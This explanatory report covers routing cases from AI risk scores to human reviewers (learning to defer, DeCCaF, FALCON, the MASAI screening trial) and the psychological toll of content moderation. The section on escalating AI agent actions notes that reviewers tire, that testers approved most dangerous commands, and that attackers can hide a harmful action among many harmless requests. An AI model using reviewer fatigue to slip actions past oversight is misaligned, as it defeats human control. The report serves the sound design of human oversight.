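The simplest method is to give each case a risk score and send a person every case at or above a threshold. With a lower threshold, fewer harmful cases go unreviewed, but the reviewer spends more of her time on harmless ones.

If the score is a true probability, the expected-loss rule sets the threshold. Suppose that asking a person about an agent's action counts as a loss of 1 and that she stops every harmful action she sees. The threshold should then be 2% for a catastrophe with a loss of 50 and 20% for a milder harm with a loss of 5. A service that uses one threshold for every kind of harm will therefore review too many minor cases or too few serious ones.

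Many risk scores aren't probabilities. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan had a language model rate the risk of ambiguous agent actions from 0 to 100. A rating of 35 doesn't mean a 35% chance of harm, so the only way to choose a threshold for sending actions to a reviewer is to try several on cases with known answers. Turan's test set contained 42 safe actions. A threshold of 10 sent 88% of them to the reviewer, and a threshold of 35 sent 26%. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also sent the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. Turan had deliberately filled the set with hard cases, such as disguised destructive commands and harmless commands that looked alarming, so the same filter would probably do better on ordinary work.

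A system can also escalate the cases its model is least sure about. For example, a service might remove posts that the model is at least 97% sure are harmful, leave up those it is at least 97% sure are harmless, and send the rest to a moderator. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. This approach doesn't consider whether the person would do better than the model, and a blurred scan that confuses the model may confuse the radiologist just as much.

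### Learning to defer

In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed a method called learning to defer. For each case, the system estimates how likely the model and each available person are to be right, then assigns the case to whichever is most likely to be right. A simpler method might, for example, escalate any scan on which the model is less than 90% sure.

| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Who decides under a 90% threshold | Who decides under learning to defer |
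|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 97% | 95% | Model | Model |
| Unusual anatomy | 92% | 98% | Model | Radiologist |
| Blurred image | 70% | 65% | Radiologist | Model |

The hospital should repeat the blurred scan, but neither method includes that option. If one kind of error is worse than another, the system compares expected harm instead of the chances of being right.

The hard part is estimating how often a particular person will be right about a particular kind of case. The system has to learn this from that person's past decisions in cases where the truth later became known. Earlier methods for teams needed every member to judge every training case, so nine analysts would have to make 90,000 decisions to cover 10,000 cases. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one analyst's decision per case, or 10,000 in total. It trains a single model on the whole team's decisions, with the identity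 of the analyst who made each one as an input.

Some versions of learning to defer also train the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep, which makes it worse at those that people normally handle. Alves and colleagues advise against this because, if several analysts are off sick, the classifier has to take over cases it wasn't trained to handle well.

### When there isn't enough time

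In its basic form, learning to defer would send every case to one analyst if she were better than the model and all her colleagues at everything.

If the expected-loss rule justifies more reviews than reviewers have time for, an organisation can rank the cases by the expected loss that each minute of review would prevent. This is p × d × L divided by the minutes the review takes, where p is the chance of harm, d the reviewer's catch rate and L the loss. The reviewer then works down the list until her time runs out.

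Suppose an AI system is about to pay five invoices and a clerk has 18 minutes to check them. She is more likely to catch fraud in some invoices than in others because some frauds are easier to uncover.

| Invoice | Chance of fraud | Loss | Catch rate | Minutes | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $500 | 80% | 4 | $160 | $40 |
| B | 5% | $20,000 | 60% | 10 | $600 | $60 |
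| C | 10% | $4,000 | 50% | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| D | 20% | $10,000 | 10% | 8 | $200 | $25 |
| E | 2% | $30,000 | 50% | 6 | $300 | $50 |

Using this ranking, she checks C, B and E, which takes exactly 18 minutes and prevents an average loss of $1,100. If she started with the highest chance of fraud, she would check A, D and C. That would prevent only $560, and the four minutes left over would not be enough to check B or E. If she ranked the cases by expected loss (p × L), she would check D and B and prevent $800.

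Invoice D has the largest expected loss, $2,000, but she would miss nine out of ten frauds like it. The company should hold that payment or find someone better able to check it.

The ranking can fail when a single case takes much of the available time. If the clerk had only ten minutes, she would start with C, have too little time left for B, and check E instead, preventing $500 in total, whereas checking B alone would have prevented $600. Software can avoid this mistake by comparing combinations of cases, which becomes more important when several reviewers have different skills.

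### DeCCaF: costs and capacity

Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a method called DeCCaF that chooses which cases each analyst on a team sees. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's cases. It looks for the highest total chance of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit. The best analyst for a case might not get it if assigning her to a different case raises the total more.

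The solver takes the limits as an input for each batch, so a manager can change them without retraining anything when someone is on holiday. During training, worse mistakes count for more. In the main version of the test, missing a fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting a legitimate customer.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on anonymised real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The table shows the results for the main cost setting with the smaller number of alerts.

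| Who decided the flagged applications | Cost per 100 applications (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the bank rejected them all | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| The classifier and analysts, at random | 4.0 |
| The classifier and analysts, assigned by an earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| The classifier and analysts, assigned by DeCCaF | 3.4 |

About half of DeCCaF's gain over the classifier came from involving the analysts, and the other half came from choosing who saw which case. The gain from involving analysts was partly a result of the experiment's design, because Alves and colleagues designed the simulated analysts to do better on average than rejecting every case.

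The paper reports that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across six combinations of costs and alert rates. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five of them. In the sixth, where missed frauds were most expensive relative to false alarms, it didn't reliably beat random assignment. With those costs, its estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than guesses. Real analysts may be even harder to predict than simulated ones.

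DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst receives, but it assumes that her hundredth decision of the day is as good as her first.

### FALCON: a reviewer who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases the expert has handled in the current session, then uses that count and the next case itself to decide whether the expert or the AI should take it.

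The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. On one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, it starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after five cases. It falls to about 85% by the 38th case and 73% by the 60th.

Sending her a case therefore makes her slightly worse at the ones that follow. FALCON learns to allow for this by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct decision. In the paper's illustration, it gives a hard case to a mildly tired expert but leaves a later one to the AI because she is exhausted by then. The designers can also set a minimum and maximum share of cases for her.

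Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. It was more accurate than earlier methods no matter how the researchers divided the work between the expert and the AI.

These results depend on how the simulated expert behaves. In the everyday-object test, the expert's accuracy could fall from a peak of 80–100% to 40–50% during a session of 200 images. In the study of 360 experts, the share of cancers that real mammogram readers found did not change significantly as a session went on, so tracking fatigue might help much less in a job like theirs. The simulation also ignores how difficult each image is, because the expert's chance of error depends only on the number of cases already handled.

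FALCON doesn't model recovery within a session either, so it can't help decide when the reviewer should take a break. It also treats every case as equally tiring. If a social network used the same count for its moderators, a video of a killing would add no more to it than a holiday photo.

### Can escalating more actions make an agent less safe?

When Turan first calculated which actions an agent's reviewer should see, the cheapest policy was to send nearly everything. That calculation assumed that she would handle every escalated action correctly. Turan then gave her a limited capacity and assumed that her reliability, r, would fall as she went beyond it:

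r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among her first 25 reviews. Her chance of stopping one falls to 50% by the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions and varied the threshold for escalation.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
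|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When her capacity was 25, the safest policy was to send her 80 of the 125 actions. The filter wrongly allowed some dangerous actions, but she was fresher for the ones she saw, so about 12 fewer dangerous actions got through than when she reviewed all 125.

This shows that more review can do harm if reviewers tire in roughly this way. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measured it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

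Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. To see how debatable those labels were, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three different personas. The personas agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. People might disagree more or less than the personas did.

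A company should therefore measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes with their load, rather than adopt 64% as its target. Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue by burying a harmful action among many harmless requests, so limiting unnecessary escalations offers some protection against this.

### A field test in breast screening

The best test of risk-based review with real reviewers is a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard screening or AI-supported screening.

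In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the image without the marks first. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

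| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had a 29% higher cancer detection rate. Only about 7% of its mammograms scored 10 and therefore needed two readers.

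The trial mainly tested whether this would leave more women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and were either missed at the last screening or not yet visible then. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found that the rate was 12% lower in the AI group. The uncertainty range, from 35% lower to 18% higher, ruled out the 20% increase set as the trial's limit but didn't establish a reduction.

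Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, though some of the cancers might never have caused harm. An increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer would have been the clearest sign of needless diagnoses, but Hernström and colleagues found no such increase.

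Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to change their expectations, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The radiologists had instructions to call back women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 39% of those women, so they weren't simply following the software.

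This is strong evidence that an AI score can help decide where a second reader is worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence for letting low-score cases through with no review, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing which mammograms got a second reader, because the radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks. Separating these effects would have required another group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the scores and marks. The trial also counted readings, and each may take more or less time with AI.

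Other conditions that helped MASAI are often missing elsewhere. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually showed which decisions were wrong, whereas a benefits office may never find out which of its refusals were mistaken. In earlier studies of the same version of the software, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. A company with a new AI agent rarely has such a record. Tumours also don't adapt to evade the software, whereas fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

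### What can go wrong with the scores

A model is calibrated if about 2% of the cases it rates at 2% turn out to be harmful. Suppose a service has people review only posts with at least a 2% chance of being harmful, and its model rates 10,000 posts at 1%. The service expects to let 100 harmful posts through. If the true rate is 4%, it lets 400 through, and under its own rule, people should have reviewed all 10,000.

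Overconfidence that affects every score in the same way does little damage to a simple ranking, because the order stays the same. It is more serious in learning to defer, where the system compares the model's score with a person's chance of being right. If the model's scores are 99% but it is right only 85% of the time, the system will keep cases that it should have passed to a person who would be right 95% of the time.

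Scores can also change when the developer updates the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model for reading mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a hospital that keeps its old threshold may have a different number of mammograms to read twice after the update.

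Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so a lower score doesn't rule out cancer. This isn't necessarily a fault in the system, since many of these cancers may have been invisible at the time. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

The worst misses are likely to be harms of a kind the model has never learned to recognise. A model trained on invoices from fake suppliers may give a very low risk score to an invoice from a real supplier whose bank details a thief has changed. A rule that escalates uncertain cases won't catch this invoice, because the model is confident in its score. Learning to defer won't help much either if the training data contains no fraud of this kind. A model that scores each action separately could also miss a harm spread over several actions,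 such as an agent reading a password, writing it to a file and then publishing the file.

A good overall result can hide a weakness of this kind. In MASAI, the AI group had more cancers detected overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that doesn't support the idea that AI gives these cancers lower scores. But a screening programme would need to count each type separately to find out.

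Filtering can improve a reviewer's catch rate by making harmful cases more common in her queue. But if half the cases she sees are harmful, she may start to treat a case's presence in her queue as evidence that the case is harmful. The filter's output then counts twice, first in selecting the case and again in her decision. For example, a moderator who has removed 50 threats in a row might remove a news report about a threat because she expects another threat.

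This didn't cause a general rise in false positives in MASAI, but the radiologists there also read many low-risk mammograms and could learn from the tests that followed a recall. A moderator who sees only flagged posts may have neither of these checks on her judgement. Her employer could mix ordinary posts into her queue and hide the filter's score until she has recorded her own decision.

### Why some low-score cases need a reviewer

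If a reviewer sees only high-score cases, she can discover the filter's false alarms but never its misses. Of the 1,000 cases in the first section's invented service, the filter missed five harmful ones. The service's records would show only the 15 harmful cases that reached the reviewer. Retraining the filter on her decisions wouldn't solve this, because it would learn only from the sort of cases it already flags. The service also has to send her a random sample of the cases below the threshold.

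Ranking cases by loss prevented will almost never select these ones, so the organisation has to set time aside for them. Suppose the clerk with 18 minutes spends two of them on a random invoice that the system would otherwise have paid unchecked. She no longer has time for all three of C, B and E, so she replaces E with A, and the average loss she prevents on the five invoices falls from $1,100 to $960. The company gives up an average of $140 to find out whether its estimates of fraud are right.

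The sample has to be random because a manager who picks odd-looking cases will mostly find the problems he already has in mind. It can include a larger share of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, as long as every case could be selected. The reviewer shouldn't know which cases are part of the sample, or she will expect them to be harmless. A single sample with no harmful cases is weak evidence that the other cases are harmless too. If five of 900 unreviewed cases are harmful, a random sample of 90 has a 59% chance of containing none of them.

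Reviewers also need some random cases so that their own work can be assessed fairly. Alves and colleagues point out that a system like DeCCaF may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, which would lower her measured accuracy and could make her look worse than a colleague who receives only easy ones. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would make the comparison fair and provide new training data as the analysts' skills change.

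## What does exposure to harmful material do to reviewers?

People who view violent or sexually abusive material at work may develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression or physical symptoms such as headaches. Most of the research is about content moderators, and researchers still disagree about whether more hours of exposure do more harm.

### When viewing counts as trauma

A diagnosis of PTSD requires a qualifying kind of exposure to a traumatic event. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, includes work like moderation under Criterion A4, "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of the traumatic event(s)". One of its examples is police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. A moderator who reviews videos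 of child abuse every day could therefore meet the criterion.

People can learn fear by watching what happens to others. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who starts to avoid a dangerous junction after seeing a serious crash there on television. The paper notes that fear learned this way is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than a direct physical threat, and that only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. But a moderator may review hundreds or thousands of items a day, and researchers know little about exposure on that scale.

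A diagnosis of PTSD under the DSM-5 requires symptoms as well as exposure. A person must have at least one intrusion symptom, such as unwanted memories or nightmares, at least one form of avoidance, at least two negative changes in thinking or mood, and at least two changes in arousal, such as poor sleep or being easily startled. The symptoms must last for more than a month and cause significant distress or difficulty in daily life.

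### Distress, cut-offs and diagnoses

A moderator who cries after watching a video is distressed, but this may be an ordinary reaction that passes by the next day. If she scores above the clinical cut-off on a symptom questionnaire, she probably has a disorder, but a clinician has to check her symptoms against the full criteria to diagnose it.

On the PTSD questionnaire that Gauthier and colleagues used, people rate each symptom from 0 to 4, and the cut-off is 27.5. Someone who gave the top rating to seven symptoms of low mood, poor sleep and irritability would score 28, which is above the cut-off. But if she had no intrusive memories and did not avoid reminders of the trauma, a clinician could not diagnose her with PTSD.

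The share of moderators counted as distressed also depends on the cut-off researchers choose. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that 34.6% of moderators in Spence's earlier research had moderate to severe distress and 47.6% exceeded a lower threshold associated with depression, though neither figure is a rate of diagnosed illness.

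Clinicians have diagnosed PTSD in moderators. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe one such patient at a hospital in Barcelona. A case report shows that moderators can develop PTSD, but not how often they do.

### A survey of 166 moderators

Gauthier and colleagues ran two studies to estimate how common these problems are. For the larger, they emailed moderators at contractors linked to a major technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The 166 moderators in the analysis were 28 years old on average, worked about 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About two-thirds had reviewed material showing children being physically or sexually abused.

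In this group, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% scored above the one for depression. Physical symptoms were at least moderate in 68.7%, and 18.3% reported hazardous drinking. Over two weeks, the moderators had an average of 13 intrusive memories related to their work.

The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8%, which is the share who scored above the cut-off among the 90 moderators who reported a trauma that met the DSM-5 definition. The questionnaire covered traumas from any part of their lives, so some of the 43 people above the cut-off may have had symptoms from a car crash or an assault. Judging by the averages, the researchers gave the other 76 moderators a score of zero, although some of them may have had symptoms that the questionnaire didn't count.

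Gauthier and colleagues compare these results with general-population rates, which range by country from 0.2% to 8.4% for PTSD and from 2.2% to 10.4% for depression. But those rates come from diagnostic interviews, which usually find fewer cases than questionnaires do. A fairer comparison would give moderators and people in similar jobs the same questionnaire, as the second study did.

### Moderators and their colleagues in Seattle

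The second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing material at work. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. The moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing material. Everyone filled in questionnaires and had a clinical interview with a doctoral trainee, and licensed psychologists supervised the ratings.

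| Result at the start | Moderators (19) | Data labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cut-off (questionnaire) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the depression cut-off (questionnaire) | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression (interview) | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| At least moderate physical symptoms (questionnaire) | 89.5% | 50.0% |
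| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Nearly a third of the support staff in the comparison group also passed the depression cut-off, so much of the 42.1% among moderators may have nothing to do with disturbing material. The difference between the groups on this measure was small enough to be due to chance. But support staff often deal with frustrated customers and strict schedules, and if this work makes them unwell, the comparison will understate the effect of moderation.

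The interviews gave stronger evidence of a difference in depression. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, compared with nobody in the other group. If three cases fell at random among these 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

The difference in past depression involved 18 people, 11 of them moderators. It is hard to interpret because nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job. Moderation may have made some of them depressed, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to take the job or volunteer for the study.

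### Why did the interviews find so little PTSD?

Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but only one had PTSD according to the interviews. This is partly because the questionnaire asked about symptoms from any trauma, while the interviewers asked specifically about moderation work and related symptoms. A moderator with nightmares about an old car accident could reach the questionnaire's cut-off without having work-related PTSD.

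A questionnaire produces false alarms, as an AI filter does. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers have PTSD, and that a questionnaire identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 230 people, or 23%, of whom only 40 have PTSD. Using that 23% as an estimate of how common PTSD is would greatly overstate the true rate of 5%. The questionnaire can still be useful, since those 40 people need help and some of the other 190 may have a different problem.

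The interview, by contrast, can understate harm. Someone may tell a stranger less than she would write on a form, or have severe nightmares and poor sleep but one symptom too few for a diagnosis. The estimate of one case in 19 is also very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 26%.

The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average than the comparison group's, with an effect size of 1.50. Much of this gap probably comes from how they scored symptoms. They recorded a qualifying trauma for only one of the 26 comparison workers, who scored one point, and the other 25 scored zero. On a questionnaire, though, about two-thirds of the comparison group had reported a trauma at some point in their lives. The moderators' average score was low, at about 5 out of 80.

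Three months later, the interviewers again found PTSD in one moderator and in nobody from the comparison group. They still rated the moderators' symptoms as somewhat more severe, and the moderators reported more work-related intrusive memories. The groups no longer differed reliably in depression or physical symptoms, but moderators reported more problems with cannabis.

The studies took place between June 2021 and August 2024, partly during the pandemic, when isolation may have affected both groups. Microsoft funded them but, according to the paper, had no role in their design, analysis or publication.

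### Do more hours do more harm?

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company. Moderators who saw material they found distressing every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering. An earlier anonymous survey by Spence and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern.

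Only moderators who saw distressing material daily had clearly higher average distress. Those who saw it weekly or monthly had almost the same average as those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but it looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. General wellbeing did not vary reliably with exposure.

The survey question also combined what moderators saw with how they reacted to it. Suppose two moderators review the same material. One is already depressed and is distressed by something in it every day, while the other is distressed once a month. The survey would record this as a difference in exposure.

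Gauthier and colleagues instead asked how many hours a day people spent sorting potentially distressing content. Among the 90 international moderators who reported a qualifying trauma, hours did not reliably predict the severity of PTSD symptoms (p = .32). If hours made no difference, a link at least this strong would appear by chance in about a third of similar samples, but this doesn't show that longer hours are harmless.

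Each extra hour a day was associated with an estimated 0.64 more points on the PTSD scale, with a 95% range from 0.64 fewer points to 1.91 more. If the effect is the same for each hour, four extra hours could be associated with a score anywhere from about 2.6 points lower to 7.6 points higher. An increase of 7.6 points is more than a quarter of the cut-off score.

The study also provides little evidence about the effects of long hours, because few participants worked them. Moderators typically spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, possibly because employers had set limits. If harm rises sharply after six hours, a sample like this would largely miss the increase. Gauthier and colleagues suggest a "conditional dose effect", in which working conditions and personal reactions matter more than hours as long as hours stay within a narrow range.

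The statistical model may also have understated the effect, because it compared people with different hours but similar numbers of intrusive memories and similar distress about them. If longer hours cause more distressing memories, and these memories lead to PTSD, the estimate leaves out the harm that hours do through those memories.

People who suffer may also cut their hours or leave. If a moderator who becomes ill drops from six hours to two, while a colleague who can cope stays at six, a later survey would show more illness at two hours than at six.

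PTSD severity was more closely linked to distress about intrusive memories (standardised coefficient 0.49) than to hours (0.09). It was also linked to negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure" (0.67), and to avoidant coping, which includes denial and drinking to forget (0.31). In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse PTSD and depression symptoms, and those who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed.

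These links don't show that a moderator's reactions matter more than what she has to watch. Distress about intrusive memories is a symptom of PTSD, and gloomy thoughts are part of depression, so some of the overlap comes from measuring the same symptoms twice. Illness can also lead people to avoid things and think badly of their workplace.

Gauthier and colleagues' follow-up provides only weak evidence about cause and effect. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start predicted worse PTSD and depression symptoms three months later, while hours and other working conditions did not. But the reported models don't adjust for how ill people already were. Someone who was depressed at the start would probably have had negative thoughts then and might still be depressed three months later. The PTSD models also included only about 25 people.

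All this evidence is compatible with longer exposure causing harm, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a review of other occupations that links greater exposure to trauma at work to PTSD. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing moderators before and after an employer changes its limit on hours, or by randomly assigning people to different limits.

### What happens over a year?

Few studies follow moderators over time, so *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) draws on research about emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, who are also regularly exposed to trauma and have a higher risk of traumatic stress.

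*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employs both the moderators and the researchers. TaskUs had screened the moderators before hiring for traits it expected to reduce the risk of harm, and it offered them resilience training. On a secondary trauma scale from 10 to 50, where scores up to 22 count as low, they averaged 21.1 after about two months in the job and 21.5 after about eight. The 131 who answered again at around 14 months averaged 21.2. Burnout rose by about one point.

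This is reasonable evidence against a general decline among these moderators in their first year or so. The study can't show how the job had affected them before the first survey, when some had been moderating for up to three months. It also had no comparison group, and moderators without the screening and training might have done worse.

A stable average can also hide large changes in individuals. Among the 131 moderators who completed all three surveys, the average secondary trauma score rose by only one point, but the paper's test results imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of nearly ten points. Some of that variation is measurement error, but some moderators probably got considerably worse while others improved.

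### Numbness and lasting effects

Moderators often describe becoming numb. Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old in India, views at least 800 videos and images a day for a company that uses them to train AI. According to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*, which retells a Guardian report, she couldn't sleep for the first few months. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said, though she still has bad dreams some nights.

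Becoming less sensitive to harmful material may help moderators get through a shift. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites research in which moderators adapted this way over time. It also describes a balance in which they keep an emotional distance at work but still react normally to distressing events in their own lives.

In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, Kauna Malgwi, who trained in clinical psychology before she worked as a Facebook moderator, writes that moderators often describe horrific videos as flatly as they would a spreadsheet error. She bases this on early impressions from a study she has not yet finished. She considers this numbness useful during a shift but a warning sign of later illness. It can last after work, and she describes moderators who lose joy, intimacy and empathy at home too. Detachment from other people and an inability to feel positive emotions are both among the DSM-5's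 symptoms of PTSD.

Numbness therefore makes a questionnaire about distress harder to interpret. A moderator who reports little distress may have learned to detach herself from the work, or may no longer feel much about anything. Asking whether she still enjoys seeing her friends would help to distinguish the two. Malgwi also argues that traumatised moderators make less accurate decisions, which would mean that protecting reviewers also protects the quality of review. This is plausible, but she gives no figures.

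Some effects last after the job ends. Raina Singh, who worked as a data annotator in India, first reviewed short text messages for signs of scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice to material that included child sexual abuse, and later to pornography. A year after leaving, she still felt nauseous at the thought of sex and sometimes felt like a stranger in her own body with her partner.

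Singh's symptoms began during the job, but symptoms may also appear later. The DSM-5 allows for delayed PTSD, in which a person doesn't meet the full criteria until at least six months after the trauma. Gauthier, Spence, Savio and their colleagues all recruited people who were still in the job, so their studies would miss moderators who became ill after leaving, and nobody knows how common this is.

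### Does anyone escape harm?

According to The Siasat Daily, the sociologist Milagros Miceli told The Guardian that some moderators might not be harmed by the work, but that she had "yet to see evidence of that". She also said the work was comparable to any lethal industry.

Many moderators in the surveys did not show harm at a clinical level. In Spence and DeMarco's sample, 24.4% of moderators scored in the healthy range for psychological distress, and another 32.5% had low scores that were also below the clinical level. About three-quarters of the international moderators Gauthier surveyed were below the cut-off for PTSD, and about half were below the cut-off for depression. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

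Some moderators had low scores despite heavy exposure. Of the 46 who saw distressing material every day, 16 (35%) scored below the clinical level, compared with 75 (66%) of the other 114.

Selective drop-out could make these results too optimistic, because moderators who become ill may leave before anyone surveys them. Suppose a company hires 100 moderators and 30 become ill. If 15 of those 30 leave, along with 14 of the healthy ones, a survey of the remaining 71 will show that 21% are ill, although 30% of the original group became ill. The survey would still correctly show that 56 moderators were healthy, because drop-out can only remove people from the results.

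Savio and colleagues' study shows signs of selective drop-out. It included only people who had answered a survey both in their first three months and again between five and ten months, so it missed anyone who left early. Only 131 of the 311 participants answered a third survey. The paper's averages imply that by the second survey, the other 180 already had somewhat worse scores than those 131 for secondary trauma (22.3 compared with 20.4) and burnout (19.4 compared with 17.7). Some of the 180 may have joined too late for a third survey, and the researchers couldn't tell who had left the company.

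Non-response is a smaller problem in Spence and DeMarco's survey, because about 80% of the company's moderators took part. Even if all of the roughly 40 who didn't had moderate or severe distress, about 60% of the moderators would not have it. But this calculation covers only current staff, and some of them may have understated their symptoms because the survey reached them through their employer.

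A low score also doesn't prove that the job did no harm. A moderator could go from very happy to just all right and still score well below a cut-off. To detect that change, researchers would have to assess people before their first shift and follow them after they leave, and none of these studies did both.

Miceli's evidence may help explain her view. In an interview, she describes the *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a project in which data workers interview one another and publish their accounts. Shared experience helps them win trust and ask good questions, so they may find harms that a questionnaire misses. But the project is likely to attract people with something to report, and it can't show how many others are well.

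Surveys contradict her statement if it means that all moderators become clinically ill. It could still be true that the job has some lasting effect on every moderator, since nobody has measured that.

### Data labelers and red-teamers

Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group included only data labelers who did not expect disturbing material, so the group's results don't apply to labelers who sort images of abuse or rate violent text. Singh's case shows how little a job title reveals about exposure. When she objected to the material, the company replied that the work was data annotation, which her contract covered. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that labelers in Kenya have to look at horrific content for many hours at a stretch.

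The findings about moderators probably apply well to these workers. Someone who labels a video of a real killing sees the same event as a moderator who removes the video, and viewing it for work can meet the same DSM-5 criterion. The labeler may even have to watch more closely if the task is to outline a weapon or mark when the violence starts.

The evidence on text is thinner. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a case study of people who rated online comments, found that toxic content distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work. The study doesn't establish how many of them developed a disorder. Researchers who build collections of toxic text rarely report how the work affects annotators. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two works that commented on emotional support for annotators.

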